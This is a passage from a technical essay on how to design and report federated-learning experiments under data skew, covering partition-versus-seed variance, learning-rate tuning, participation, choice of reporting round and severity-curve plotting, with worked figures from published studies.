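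1. Subtract FedAvg's accuracy from FedProx's on each partition. The leads are 1.9, 4.0, 1.7, 8.0 and 3.0 points.
2. Average them, which gives 3.7 points.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the five leads, 2.6 points, and divide it by $\sqrt5$ to get the standard error of the average, 1.1 points.

Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of $\sqrt{8.0^2/5+6.9^2/5}$, or 4.7 points. The same average lead is more than three standard errors in the paired analysis but less than one in the unpaired analysis. With five partitions, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average lead, so the paired interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.9 points.

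Pairing helps even more when two methods respond to the partitions in nearly the same way. FedGPS beat VHL by 1.2, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 points across five partitions. The average lead is about 1 point, with a standard error of 0.1 when the results are paired and 2.0 when they are not.

Pairing only works if every method gets the same partitions. Code that draws the split from a shared random generator can give each method a different split, because methods draw different numbers of random values beforehand. Judging from the spread in these experiments, the difference between two runs of FedAvg would then have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Saving each partition as a file of image indices that every method loads avoids the problem.

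A paired lead still applies only to the setting where researchers measured it. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg on three of the five partitions, with an average lead of 0.8 points and a standard error of 1.1, effectively a tie. With 100 clients, it won on all five, by an average of 13.8 points. With 500 clients, it trailed by 9 points on the one partition that Yang and colleagues tried.

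The number of clients may not be the cause, because the participation rate also matters. On one of the 100-client partitions, SCAFFOLD led FedAvg by 12 points when a tenth of the clients took part in each round, tied with it at a fifth, and trailed it by 3 points at a half, which was the rate in the ten-client experiment.

On CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, SCAFFOLD averaged 0.9 points higher than FedAvg, but only because it won by 7 points on one of the five partitions. It was level or slightly behind on the other four. Reporting the lead for each partition makes such cases visible.

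These experiments are stronger evidence about the spread between partitions than about which method is best. Yang and colleagues were testing their own method against others. They report the best accuracy each run reached in any round, which favors methods whose accuracy fluctuates between rounds. They also list one fixed setting per method, with a learning rate of 0.01 for FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, so a method that needs a different rate will look worse than it is. In their critical-difference diagram of the methods' ranks, most of the existing methods overlap.

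### Why training seeds alone mislead

Many papers report a standard deviation over three training seeds on one partition. Yang and colleagues also trained every method with three seeds on each of the five ten-client CIFAR-10 partitions. Each cell below gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Partition | FedAvg | FedProx | FedProx's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 2.1 |
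| 2 | 82.3 ± 2.8 | 83.4 ± 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 80.1 ± 0.6 | 82.9 ± 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 68.7 ± 0.2 | 77.4 ± 0.7 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 69.1 ± 3.4 | 68.6 ± 1.0 | -0.5 |

A group that used partition 1 would report 84.3 ± 0.7 for FedAvg, and a group that used partition 4 would report 68.7 ± 0.2. These results would differ by almost 16 points at the same alpha, with the same network and code, although each would seem precise. Comparisons between methods also depend on the partition. FedProx leads by 8.7 points on partition 4, many times either standard deviation, but has no lead on partition 5.

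Averaging over training seeds also cut FedProx's mean lead from 3.7 points to 2.8 and raised its standard error from 1.1 to 1.6. The 95% interval, now -1.5 to 7.2 points, no longer excludes a tie. On partitions 2 and 5, FedAvg had scored worst with the first of the three training seeds, which made FedProx's lead look larger and more consistent than it was. Running each of five partitions only once can therefore still make a result look more certain than it is.

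The opposite mistake is to treat all 15 runs as independent. FedAvg's 15 scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{15}$ gives a standard error of 1.8 points. This is too small because the three runs on each partition share its difficulty, so the 15 runs cover only five independent partitions. Averaging the runs on each partition first, then computing the standard error from the five averages, gives the correct value of 3.3 points.

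### Dividing a fixed number of runs

The experiment with three training seeds makes it possible to estimate the two sources of variation separately. Let $\sigma_P$ be the standard deviation that comes from the partition and $\sigma_T$ the one that comes from the training seed. With $P$ partitions and $S$ training runs on each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{PS}}.$$

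For FedAvg's accuracy, $\sigma_P$ is about 7.4 points and $\sigma_T$ is about 2.0. For FedProx's lead over FedAvg on the same partition, they are about 3.2 and 2.3. The table applies these values to four ways of dividing 15 runs per method.

| Partitions × training seeds | Standard error of FedAvg's accuracy | Standard error of FedProx's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 15 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 × 5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
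| 5 × 3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 15 × 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With one partition and 15 training seeds, a researcher would compute a standard error of about 0.5 for FedAvg's accuracy, but the true uncertainty in its accuracy at that alpha is 7.4.

The estimates are rough because they come from five partitions and three seeds, but the ordering does not depend on them. For a fixed number of runs, increasing $P$ shrinks the first term under the root and leaves the second unchanged. Drawing a new partition takes almost no compute, so the best plan is to give every run a new partition and a new training seed, and to use the same set of partitions for all methods. The spread between runs then includes both sources of variation. Repeating two or three partitions with extra training seeds is enough to show how much variation comes from each source.

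If a study is about one particular partition, such as a real federation of four hospitals, only the training seed should vary between repeated runs. The conclusions then apply only to that federation.

More partitions also narrow the confidence interval by reducing its multiplier, which is 4.30 for three partitions, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. If the paired leads have standard deviation $s$, the interval extends $2.5s$ either way with three partitions, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten. Going from three to five halves the interval's width, so five is a sensible minimum wherever the comparison matters.

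Severe levels need more partitions than mild ones. Results hardly vary between random splits at the IID end, so a few runs are enough there, but they can differ by 30 points between partitions at the severe end. With 30 runs per method and six levels, an experimenter could use three partitions for each of the three mildest levels and seven for each of the three most severe. If 30 runs are too many, it is better to drop a mild level than to cut the severe levels to one partition each.

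Choosing the partition seeds before any training prevents a researcher from quietly replacing partitions on which a new method does badly. Leaving out failed runs can also bias a comparison. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 clients, FedDecorr, which tries to keep a model's internal features from becoming redundant, gave no valid result on two of the five partitions. Yang and colleagues list its average over the other three, 66.7%, beside the five-partition averages of other methods. FedAvg did worst on the two missing partitions, so it averages 46.7% over all five but 51.4% over the three that FedDecorr completed. A fair comparison uses only the partitions that both methods finished and reports the failures separately.

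Readers also need enough detail to check the partitions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend always reporting alpha, the random seeds, the classes each client holds and a histogram of client sizes. Yang and colleagues print heat maps of the class counts for each partition but do not report a measured severity. A distance for each partition would have helped show whether partitions 4 and 5 were more skewed than the others or merely harder at the same skew.

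## What to hold fixed, what to tune and which round to report

After saving the partitions, the experimenter still has to choose the learning rate, participation rate, number of local epochs, number of rounds, and which round's accuracy to report. Each choice can change the shape of a severity curve, sometimes more than switching methods does.

### The best learning rate depends on the skew

Hsu and colleagues searched for the learning rate separately in every setting. They split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients at eight values of alpha, with one or five local epochs and with 5, 10, 20 or 40 clients per round. In each setting they ran FedAvg for 10,000 rounds at eight learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.3, averaged the results for each rate over five partitions, and kept the best rate.

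Near the IID end, learning rates across about two orders of magnitude gave good accuracy. At low alpha with few clients per round, the workable range narrowed and FedAvg needed careful tuning. A likely reason is that a few very skewed clients hold only some of the classes, so a large step overwrites what the model had learned about the others. A learning rate kept fixed for the whole sweep can therefore fall outside the workable range as alpha decreases, and accuracy then drops sharply even if the method could have handled the data at a different rate.

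Momentum at the server (FedAvgM) raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9% in the most skewed setting. The search covered 48 combinations of momentum and learning rate for FedAvgM, but only eight learning rates for FedAvg. One of the six momentum values was zero, which makes FedAvgM identical to FedAvg, so FedAvgM could not do worse than FedAvg on the data used to choose the settings. The settings also seem to have been chosen by test accuracy, because the clients held all 50,000 training images, leaving none for validation. Neither the larger search nor the use of test accuracy could plausibly produce a gain of 47 points, but either could produce a gain of one or two.

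Momentum also changes the step size. If the same update arrives round after round, momentum $\beta$ adds up $1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots$ copies of it, so the effective learning rate is $\eta/(1-\beta)$, where $\eta$ is the clients' learning rate. This matters for Gustavo Bertoli's Flower library reproduction of the CIFAR-10 comparison by Hsu and colleagues. Bertoli tuned the learning rate and momentum of FedAvgM at each alpha, and the published commands run FedAvg at the same learning rate without momentum.

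| alpha | Learning rate for both methods | FedAvgM's momentum | FedAvgM's effective rate | Ratio to FedAvg's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.997 | 0.1 | 333 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.00001 and below | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 100 |

FedAvgM's effective learning rate stays between 0.03 and 0.1 at every level, while FedAvg runs at a rate 10 to 333 times smaller. The reproduction reports that FedAvgM is consistently better, but an unknown part of that lead comes from running FedAvg at a rate chosen for another method. The original study tuned FedAvg separately, so it is better evidence that momentum helps.

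### Tuning once or at every level

Suppose an experimenter tries two learning rates for methods A and B and gets these accuracies, in percent:

| | Mild skew | Severe skew |
|---|---|---|
| A, rate 0.1 | 80 | 45 |
| A, rate 0.01 | 76 | 60 |
| B, rate 0.1 | 78 | 58 |
| B, rate 0.01 | 74 | 59 |

If the experimenter tunes on the mild split and keeps the rate, A falls by 35 points and B by 20, so B looks much more robust. If the experimenter tunes at each level, A falls from 80% to 60% and B from 78% to 59%, and the two are nearly equal.

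Researchers can legitimately tune a method at every severity level or at only one. Tuning at every level measures the best the method can do at each severity when the operator can tune on the real federation. Tuning once measures how well a setting carries over to a federation whose skew the operator misjudged. That result depends on the level used for tuning, so a paper has to state which level it was.

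Retuning matters more for some methods than for others. *FedMuon* (2025), which presents an optimiser for federated training, lists the learning rates that a search selected at alphas of 10 and 0.1. Plain FedAvg kept a rate of 0.1 at both levels, on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. With the Adam optimiser, the best rate on Fashion-MNIST dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 as skew increased, so using a single rate would have been unfair only to the Adam version. But 0.1 was also the largest value in FedAvg's grid, so its true optimum may be higher and may move with skew after all. When the best value lies at the edge of a grid, the grid needs extending.

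With five methods, nine configurations per method and two tuning partitions, tuning at all six levels takes 540 runs, compared with 90 for tuning at one level. A compromise is to tune at the IID end, in the steep part of the curve and at the most severe level, which takes 270 runs. If a method's best configuration is the same at all three, the levels in between can use it too.

Settings should be tuned on different partitions from those used for the reported results. In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026) chose every setting on seeds 1 to 5 and reported results on seeds 6 to 10, with a new partition for each seed. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1 with 100 clients, tuning selected two local epochs for FedAvg. On the new seeds, two epochs scored 60.2%, below both one epoch (60.7%) and ten (60.5%), and varied most between seeds. The differences are small, but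 they show that the tuning had picked up chance features of five partitions, which reporting on the tuning seeds would have hidden.

### Participation and the amount of local work

Morafah and colleagues found that training at least 40% of the clients in each round greatly reduced the effect of skew, both at alpha = 0.1 and when each client held 30% of the classes. Performance was poor when fewer than 10% of clients took part. They recommend participation rates between 10% and 40%, because a higher rate can hide the weakness that the experiment is meant to expose.

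The masking occurs partly because rounds with more clients include more classes. In the earlier example of 100 one-class clients, a round of ten clients covers about 6.7 classes on average, while a round of 40 covers nearly all ten, so the average of the clients' updates is much less lopsided.

In two other studies, the effect of participation also depended on skew. Hsu and colleagues found that adding clients per round helped least when the data were identically distributed. Seo, Catak and Rong (2025), in *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset*, trained 1, 2, 5 or 10 of ten clients in each round. The number of clients made almost no difference to final accuracy on an IID split, but at alpha = 0.1 low participation lowered accuracy and made it fluctuate more. A severity curve will therefore usually be steeper at low participation.

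Whether high participation "masks" skew depends on the federation the test represents. For millions of phones, a test with 40% participation is too easy. For ten hospitals that all take part in every round, full participation is realistic, and a lower rate would exaggerate the problem. The experimenter should choose the rate to match the intended use and hold it fixed across severity levels. If the results are meant to cover both cases, a second rate is worth running, because SCAFFOLD can beat FedAvg at one participation rate and lose to it at another, as in the FedGPS experiments.

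Fixing the number of local epochs does not always fix the amount of local training. Seo and colleagues point out that unequal client sizes increase the average amount of local training under FedAvg's weighting. If one client has 10 examples and another has 90, the average number of examples processed per epoch, weighted by client size, is $(10\times10+90\times90)/100=82$. With 50 examples each, it is 50. In their IID experiments, FedAvg converged faster when client sizes were more unequal because of this extra training.

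In general, the weighted average is $1+\mathrm{CV}^2$ times the plain average, where CV is the coefficient of variation of the client sizes. The recipe that splits each class among the clients makes their sizes more unequal as alpha falls. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, the formula for CV in that recipe gives, with ten clients, 1.45 times the weighted local work of an equal split, and with 100 clients, 1.9 times. Lowering alpha therefore has some of the same effect as raising the number of local epochs. Fixing the number of local steps instead of epochs removes this side effect, though small clients then go through their data more often.

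### Why studies disagree about local epochs

Morafah and colleagues found that FedAvg's global model does best with few local epochs, and that extra epochs hurt more under a Dirichlet split than when clients hold a fixed share of the classes. By contrast, Seo and colleagues found that going from the fewest to the most local epochs they tested raised accuracy by 1.7 points on a non-IID split of CIFAR-10, from 56.2% to 57.9%, but lowered it by 1.6 points on an IID split.

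The two groups trained in quite different ways. Seo and colleagues measure the amount of movement per round as

$$u=\frac{\eta\,E\,|D|}{B\,K},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set, so that $|D|/K$ is the size of one client's share. It is the learning rate multiplied by the number of local steps.

| | Morafah and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 10 |
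| Clients per round | 10 | 10 |
| Images per client, on average | 500 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Local momentum | 0.9 | none |

Local momentum of 0.9 can multiply the step by up to ten, so Morafah and colleagues' effective learning rate is up to 0.1, or 20 times that of Seo and colleagues. Each of Morafah and colleagues' clients has a tenth as many images, so it takes a tenth as many steps per epoch at the same batch size. One epoch can therefore move a client's model about twice as far. Their rounds also include only a tenth of the clients, so client drift is less likely to cancel out. In this setup, extra epochs mostly add drift.

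Seo and colleagues started from a low learning rate with every client participating, a setting where extra local training still helped. Their learning-rate results support this explanation. On the non-IID split, going from the smallest to the largest rate raised accuracy by 15.5 points, about nine times the 1.7-point gain from extra epochs. The base rate was too low for that split, and extra epochs partly made up for it. The gain from extra epochs is also small compared with the differences between partitions when there are ten clients. Neither experiment retuned the learning rate for each number of epochs, so neither isolates the effect of epochs.

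Xiao and colleagues varied the number of epochs $E$ and the learning rate $\eta$ together, in 90 FedAvg runs that crossed five values of $E$ with three values of $\eta E$. At least one of the three runs diverged in nine of the 30 combinations of dataset, $E$ and $\eta E$. On CIFAR-10, the best combination was two epochs at a rate of 0.05. On CIFAR-100, that combination diverged on every seed, and the best was one epoch at a rate of 0.1. At a rate of 0.03, however, two epochs were best on CIFAR-100 too, so the best number of epochs should be interpreted together with its learning rate.

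More local training can also help some clients and not others. In the same paper's main experiment on CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, FedAvg's average accuracy was about the same with one local epoch as with ten, but its bottom-10% accuracy rose from 28.7% to 35.6%. At alpha = 0.5, one epoch gave a stable average of 67.8%, while ten gave 51.2% with a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds.

A workable protocol fixes the number of epochs according to how limited communication is, tunes the learning rate, and repeats the sweep with a second number of epochs. Dropping diverged runs would make the settings that diverge look better than they are. Xiao and colleagues kept these runs and scored them at the level of random guessing from the point of divergence.

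### How many rounds, and which one to report

A fixed number of rounds favours methods that learn quickly. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) therefore shows validation accuracy on a text dataset after 200, 500 and 1,000 rounds. Reporting two or three budgets helps to distinguish a method that learns slowly under skew from one that settles at a worse model. Methods also differ in how much data they send per round. SCAFFOLD sends about twice as much as FedAvg, so at equal traffic it gets about half as many rounds.

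Skew also makes accuracy fluctuate from round to round. At alpha = 0.1, Morafah and colleagues found that FedAvg's accuracy varied by up to 7 points over the last ten rounds, and the final round differed from the ten-round average by about 4 points. They recommend averaging over the last $C\cdot K$ rounds, which is ten rounds when a tenth of 100 clients take part in each round. *FedDuA* (2025) similarly chooses settings by validation accuracy averaged over the last five rounds.

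Many papers report the best round on the test set instead. *FedPM* (2025) averages each seed's best test accuracy over three seeds. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which has four clients and 50 rounds, picks each experiment's best round on the pooled test set. A real federation could not choose a round this way, because the choice requires the test labels. The *Field Guide* likewise notes that choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy shows an algorithm's upper limit but is not a practical way to tune.

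Picking the best test round also flattens severity curves. Suppose accuracy over the last 50 rounds fluctuates independently around a steady level. The best of the 50 is then about 2.25 standard deviations above that level. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points on an IID split and 2 points on a severe one, picking the best round adds 0.7 points to the first and 4.5 to the second, so the accuracy drop between them looks nearly 4 points smaller than it is.

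Which round to report depends on what the federation could do in practice. If the server has validation data, it can save the model each round, and the experimenter then tests only the one with the best validation score. If it has none, the honest choice is the last round or the average over the last rounds. As an alternative, *Beyond Fixed Rounds* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no validation data to detect when training has stabilised. On medical images, the rule stopped only 4 to 34 rounds later than the best rule with validation data, and well before a fixed budget of 500 rounds.

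The reporting rule can change the size of a gain even when two methods run on the same seeds. FedStop, Xiao and colleagues' method, ends a client's local training when the expected drop in loss no longer justifies the drift. On CIFAR-10, its bottom-10% accuracy was 8.3 points above tuned FedAvg's at the final round, but 5.0 points above when averaged over the last 50 rounds. They had chosen the final round as their main result in advance, so they could not pick whichever rule gave the larger gain.

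### A controlled comparison on hospital records

The most direct test of how much the protocol matters comes from Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*. They trained a small neural network on two federations to predict in-hospital death from a patient's first 24 hours of data. The first federation was 12 care units in a single Boston hospital, where the emergency department held 78.7% of the 475,570 hospital stays and death rates ranged from 0.3% to 20.3%. The second was 49 American hospitals, none of which held more than 5.5% of the 99,987 stays.

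They compared seven strategies:

- FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD.
- FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi, in which the server treats the average update as a gradient and scales the step separately for each parameter.
- FedCluster, the paper's own variant of robust aggregation, which groups updates by direction and averages only the largest group.

The researchers trained every strategy for 50 rounds with three local epochs and full participation. They tuned each strategy's settings on validation data from one seed, kept the model from the best validation round, and repeated the experiment over ten seeds, each with a new split of patients into training, validation and test sets. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

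| Strategy | Configurations tried (care units / hospitals) | AUC, care units | AUC, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1 / 1 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| FedProx | 4 / 4 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
| SCAFFOLD | 12 / 14 | 0.886 | 0.819 |
| FedAdagrad | 6 / 6 | 0.878 | 0.812 |
| FedAdam | 6 / 6 | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| FedYogi | 6 / 6 | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| FedCluster | 3 / 3 | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| FedAvg-SGD (control) | 6 / 7 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
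| Centralised baseline | | 0.888 | 0.818 |

SCAFFOLD had the highest AUC on all ten seeds in both federations, so its lead is real, but it is small. The gap between the best and worst strategies was 0.019 in the care units and 0.009 in the hospitals, and SCAFFOLD's lead over the runner-up never exceeded 0.008.

The choice of round mattered much more in the care units. When the researchers scored the last round's model instead of the one with the best validation score, FedAvg's score fell by 0.084 and FedProx's by 0.070, while every other strategy's fell by less than 0.013. FedAvg's validation score peaked around round 7 on average and then declined, while SCAFFOLD's peaked around round 41. Reporting the last round would have increased SCAFFOLD's lead over FedAvg from 0.012 to more than 0.08. In the hospital federation, the best rounds were between 42 and 50, and choosing the last round instead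 of the best made almost no difference. Tertulino and colleagues suggest that a single dominant client, more than heterogeneity itself, makes the choice of round and strategy matter.

Correcting class imbalance had a comparable effect. When each client balanced its data by generating artificial examples of deaths, AUC fell on average by 0.051 in the care units and 0.019 in the hospitals. Adding diagnosis and procedure counts, which hospitals record only at discharge, raised AUC by 0.038, though this test used a different, centralised model. The title's claim therefore holds well for the care units. In the hospitals, only the artificial examples had a larger effect than the choice of strategy.

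Without tuning, SCAFFOLD would probably have ranked last in the hospitals instead of first. On the tuning seed, the tuned local learning rate raised its AUC there by 0.023 over the default rate of 0.03. The best rate was 1 in the hospitals and 0.01 in the care units. The initial grid stopped short of 1, and the researchers extended it when the best value was at its edge.

Giving every strategy the same local optimiser would have been unfair. The other strategies used Adam for local training, but SCAFFOLD collapsed within three rounds when the researchers tried it with Adam in the care units. SCAFFOLD adds the same correction to every local step in a round, and Adam's rescaling turns that correction into a constant push. The push adds up over a round, which takes more than 1,500 steps in the emergency department.

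SCAFFOLD used plain stochastic gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, so some of its lead over FedAvg could come from the optimiser rather than its drift correction. The FedAvg-SGD control combines FedAvg's averaging with the same optimiser, tuned over the same learning rates. Changing the optimiser closed about two fifths of the gap between FedAvg and SCAFFOLD, and the drift correction accounts for the rest.

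The study has several weaknesses. The researchers tuned on one seed, and they tried up to 14 configurations for SCAFFOLD but only one for FedAvg. The control evens this out only for the local optimiser, so the adaptive strategies may have benefited from their larger grids. The researchers also reused the tuned settings in 18 variants of the experiment, with different numbers of clients, epochs and rounds. SCAFFOLD came first in 17 of them, and the settings may not have suited it in the other. They did not vary the skew artificially, so the results are relevant to how to run a severity test but do not show how performance changes with severity.

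### Equal tuning budgets

A new method often gets more tuning than the baselines it is compared with. In *FedAdaVR* (2026), FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and other baselines used Flower's defaults for their method-specific settings, while the paper's own method was tuned over three server learning rates. The paper argues that Flower's maintainers had already tuned those defaults to reproduce the original publications. But the defaults suit the data and skew in those publications, and the hospital results show how much the best learning rate can differ between federations. The comparison is less uneven because all the methods were tuned over the same three client learning rates.

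*FedDuA* has a better design. On images, it tried 25 combinations of learning rates (five local by five server) for each of its main baselines. The server rates covered a lower range for the adaptive methods, which need smaller steps. These baselines therefore had equal tuning budgets, with the same number of trials over ranges that suited each method.

If a method has an extra setting, its baseline should get the same number of tuning trials, for example through a finer grid of learning rates. FedProx with a penalty of zero and FedAvgM without momentum are both FedAvg, so a search that includes those values can never do worse than FedAvg on the tuning data. To tell whether the extra setting helps, the experimenter has to score the chosen configurations on data that wasn't used for tuning.

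*FLamby* (2022), a benchmark of medical datasets, limits the amount of tuning by doing it in two stages. It first chooses the network, loss and batch size on the pooled data and keeps them for every method and for the local-only baseline. It then tunes only the settings specific to the federated strategy, including the local and server learning rates. This prevents a method from winning because it has a better network, but it is risky for severity tests because a batch size that suits pooled data may not suit small, skewed clients. Seo and colleagues gained 6.5 points on their non-IID split by going from the largest batch size to the smallest, and 3.6 on the IID split.

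Whether a benchmark tunes its methods can affect which family looks good. *Flower Hub* (2026), which reports baselines without extensive tuning, found that FedAdam, FedAdagrad and FedYogi were often weak or unstable. In *FLamby*, these three methods did best on the datasets where a federated method beat pooled training. The two benchmarks also use different datasets, so tuning may not fully explain the difference. *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions* (2025) reports that FedAvg stays stable without tuning, while newer methods need careful adjustment. This stability helps an operator who cannot tune, and a curve with untuned settings measures it, but that curve is weak evidence of how well a tuned method can handle skew.

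### Tuning on noisy validation data

A simulated federation can use a clean validation set, for example 5,000 balanced images removed from the training data before the split. Real federations often have to evaluate the model on a sample of clients' own data, and skew makes the resulting estimate noisier. Suppose a model's accuracy differs between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average over five randomly chosen clients with one class each would have a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 2 points if each client had 100 random images.

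In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) tuned five FedAdam settings by random search over 16 configurations, scoring each on a sample of validation clients. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, small samples raised the median error of the chosen configuration by up to 8 points, compared with scoring on all 100 validation clients. On three datasets with natural clients, the increase was at most 2 points. About 100 clients were enough to remove nearly all of the increase.

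They then varied the skew of the validation clients and left the training data unchanged. When every client reported, skew did not affect which configuration the search chose. When only a sample reported, the search found worse configurations if the validation clients were skewed. If an experimenter tunes at each severity level with only a few clients, the tuning gets worse as skew increases, so measured performance falls faster than the method's best performance does.

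Tuning results also depend on which clients report. When Kuo and colleagues made clients with high accuracy more likely to report, the error of the chosen CIFAR-10 model rose to 90%, the same as random guessing. Several poor configurations had zero error on some clients, as a model that always predicts "ship" would on a client with only ship images.

Noisy scores hurt elaborate tuning methods most. Hyperband, which stops weak configurations early, and BOHB, which adds a statistical model of which settings work, were the best methods with clean scores. When only 1% of the clients reported and the server added noise for privacy, whichever of the two had been best on a dataset became the worst. Random search was safer, and so was tuning on a public dataset of the same type, which avoids the clients' noise. *DP-Hype* (2025) adds that dividing 250 clients into small groups, each testing one configuration,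 gives an unreliable signal even without privacy noise.

For a severity test, the clean validation set is the better default because it keeps tuning errors from affecting the curve. An experimenter who wants to show what an operator would achieve in practice can also tune with sampled clients and plot both curves together. The gap between them is the performance lost by choosing settings without seeing every client's data.

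## Plotting and reading a severity curve on one dataset

The experimenter can plot each method's average accuracy at each severity level. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues published results that are good for practicing this, because they set label skew by measured distance, trained on ten partitions per level and reported every average with its standard deviation.

They divided four datasets among 30 clients. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are image sets with ten classes each. Physionet contains heart recordings with 27 diagnoses, and Covtype covers 30-metre squares of forest with seven types of tree cover. The Hellinger distances between clients' label mixes were about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The five methods were FedAvg, FedProx, MOON, Power-of-Choice and Rand, which picks clients at random with probability proportional to how much data they have.

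Clients trained for ten local epochs per round with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001. MOON ran for 100 rounds and the others for 40. The researchers tuned the method-specific settings but list only this one learning rate, so some of the drop in accuracy at severe levels may come from a rate that suits mild skew better. The table gives some of their curves, with accuracy in percent.

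| Dataset and method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 66.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 58.9 | 43.2 | 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 90.7 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Physionet, FedAvg | 58.0 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 41.4 | 63.7 |
| Physionet, MOON | 61.8 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 53.5 | 42.5 | 63.7 |
| Covtype, FedAvg | 95.0 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 59.1 | 95.6 |
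| Covtype, Power-of-Choice | 94.8 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 95.6 |
| Covtype, MOON | 95.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 | 57.8 | 50.5 | 95.6 |

On CIFAR-10, FedAvg's accuracy drops by 0.2 points over the first step in severity, then by 2.5, 4.6 and 15.6 points over the next three, even though the last step is the shortest. Jimenez and colleagues describe a "double threshold" at distances of 0.5 and 0.75, beyond which accuracy falls faster. Fashion-MNIST and Physionet follow the same pattern, but on Covtype FedAvg has already lost 10 points by 0.5. Both thresholds are among the five levels they tested, and a curve that steepens smoothly would give the same numbers. Telling a threshold from a gradual bend would require more levels between 0.5 and 0.9.

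### Curves that hardly move

Feature skew barely affected FedAvg's scores on the image datasets. When the researchers added more noise to some clients' images than to others', FedAvg scored 66.1% on CIFAR-10 at a feature distance of 0 and 65.8% at 0.9. When they instead divided the unaltered images among clients by average value, it scored 66.4% and 66.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg lost less than a point with either kind of split. Since FedAvg does nothing to counter skew, its flat curve suggests that these splits were not hard. A new method's flat curve on them would therefore not show that the method is robust.

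Noise did far more damage on the two tabular datasets, and the centralised baseline, trained on equally noisy data, helps to explain why. On Physionet, FedAvg fell from 58.0% to 29.4% at the highest noise level, while centralised training fell from 63.7% to 29.0%. The noise made the task harder for any model, and the differences between clients added no measurable loss. On Covtype, centralised training fell from 95.6% to 68.5% and FedAvg from 95.0% to 50.0%. The gap between them grew from less than one point to 18.5, so federated training caused an additional loss on this dataset.

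Jimenez and colleagues conclude that quantity skew does not affect the final model. That fits the image datasets, where FedAvg's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. On Physionet, however, it rose from 58.2% to 64.2% as client sizes became more unequal, matching centralised training. A few large clients probably did most of the training, which makes federated training more like training on pooled data. On Covtype, FedAvg fell from 95.0% to 90.7%, while FedProx rose from 95.0% to 95.3%.

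### What to put on the horizontal axis

Alpha needs a logarithmic axis, because on a linear axis that runs to 1000, every alpha below 10 falls in the first 1% of the width. How sharply a curve bends also depends on whether severity is plotted as the logarithm of alpha or as Hellinger distance. For ten equally common classes and independent Dirichlet draws, average Hellinger distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to alphas of about 3.5, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.03. The last stretch of FedAvg's CIFAR-10 curve is nearly six times as steep as the one before it when plotted against Hellinger distance, but about two and a half times as steep when plotted against the logarithm of alpha. The bend appears on both axes, but Hellinger distance exaggerates it because the distance has a maximum of 1, which squeezes the extreme splits together.

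Alpha can mislead in the opposite way, by spreading out levels that are practically the same. In *TCT* (2022), which divided each class of CIFAR-100 among ten clients, FedAvg scored 67.7% at alpha = 0.5, 63.5% at 0.1, 54.2% at 0.01 and 53.9% at 0.001. The effective number of clients per class is already 1.1 at alpha = 0.01 and 1.0 at 0.001, so the data could hardly become more skewed, and the flat end of the curve is not evidence of resilience. The last two points would almost coincide if plotted against a measured distance.

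The distance also has to describe the right variable. Jimenez and colleagues split wildlife records from the Serengeti by place and mobile network traffic by date. When the distance between clients' places or dates was 0.9, the distance between their label mixes was only about 0.5, and FedAvg lost about 7 points on each dataset. That loss looks mild for a distance of 0.9, but it is more than FedAvg lost at a label distance of 0.5 on any of the three datasets with supposedly balanced classes. The label distance did not account for all of the loss either. On the mobile traffic, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30 as the distance between dates went from 0.5 to 0.75, while FedAvg lost another 2.5 points.

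A practical solution is to plot accuracy against the measured distance, print the alpha beside each level, and show each partition as its own dot. Partitions with the same alpha but different distances will then appear at different positions along the distance axis.

### Points lost, errors gained and the floor

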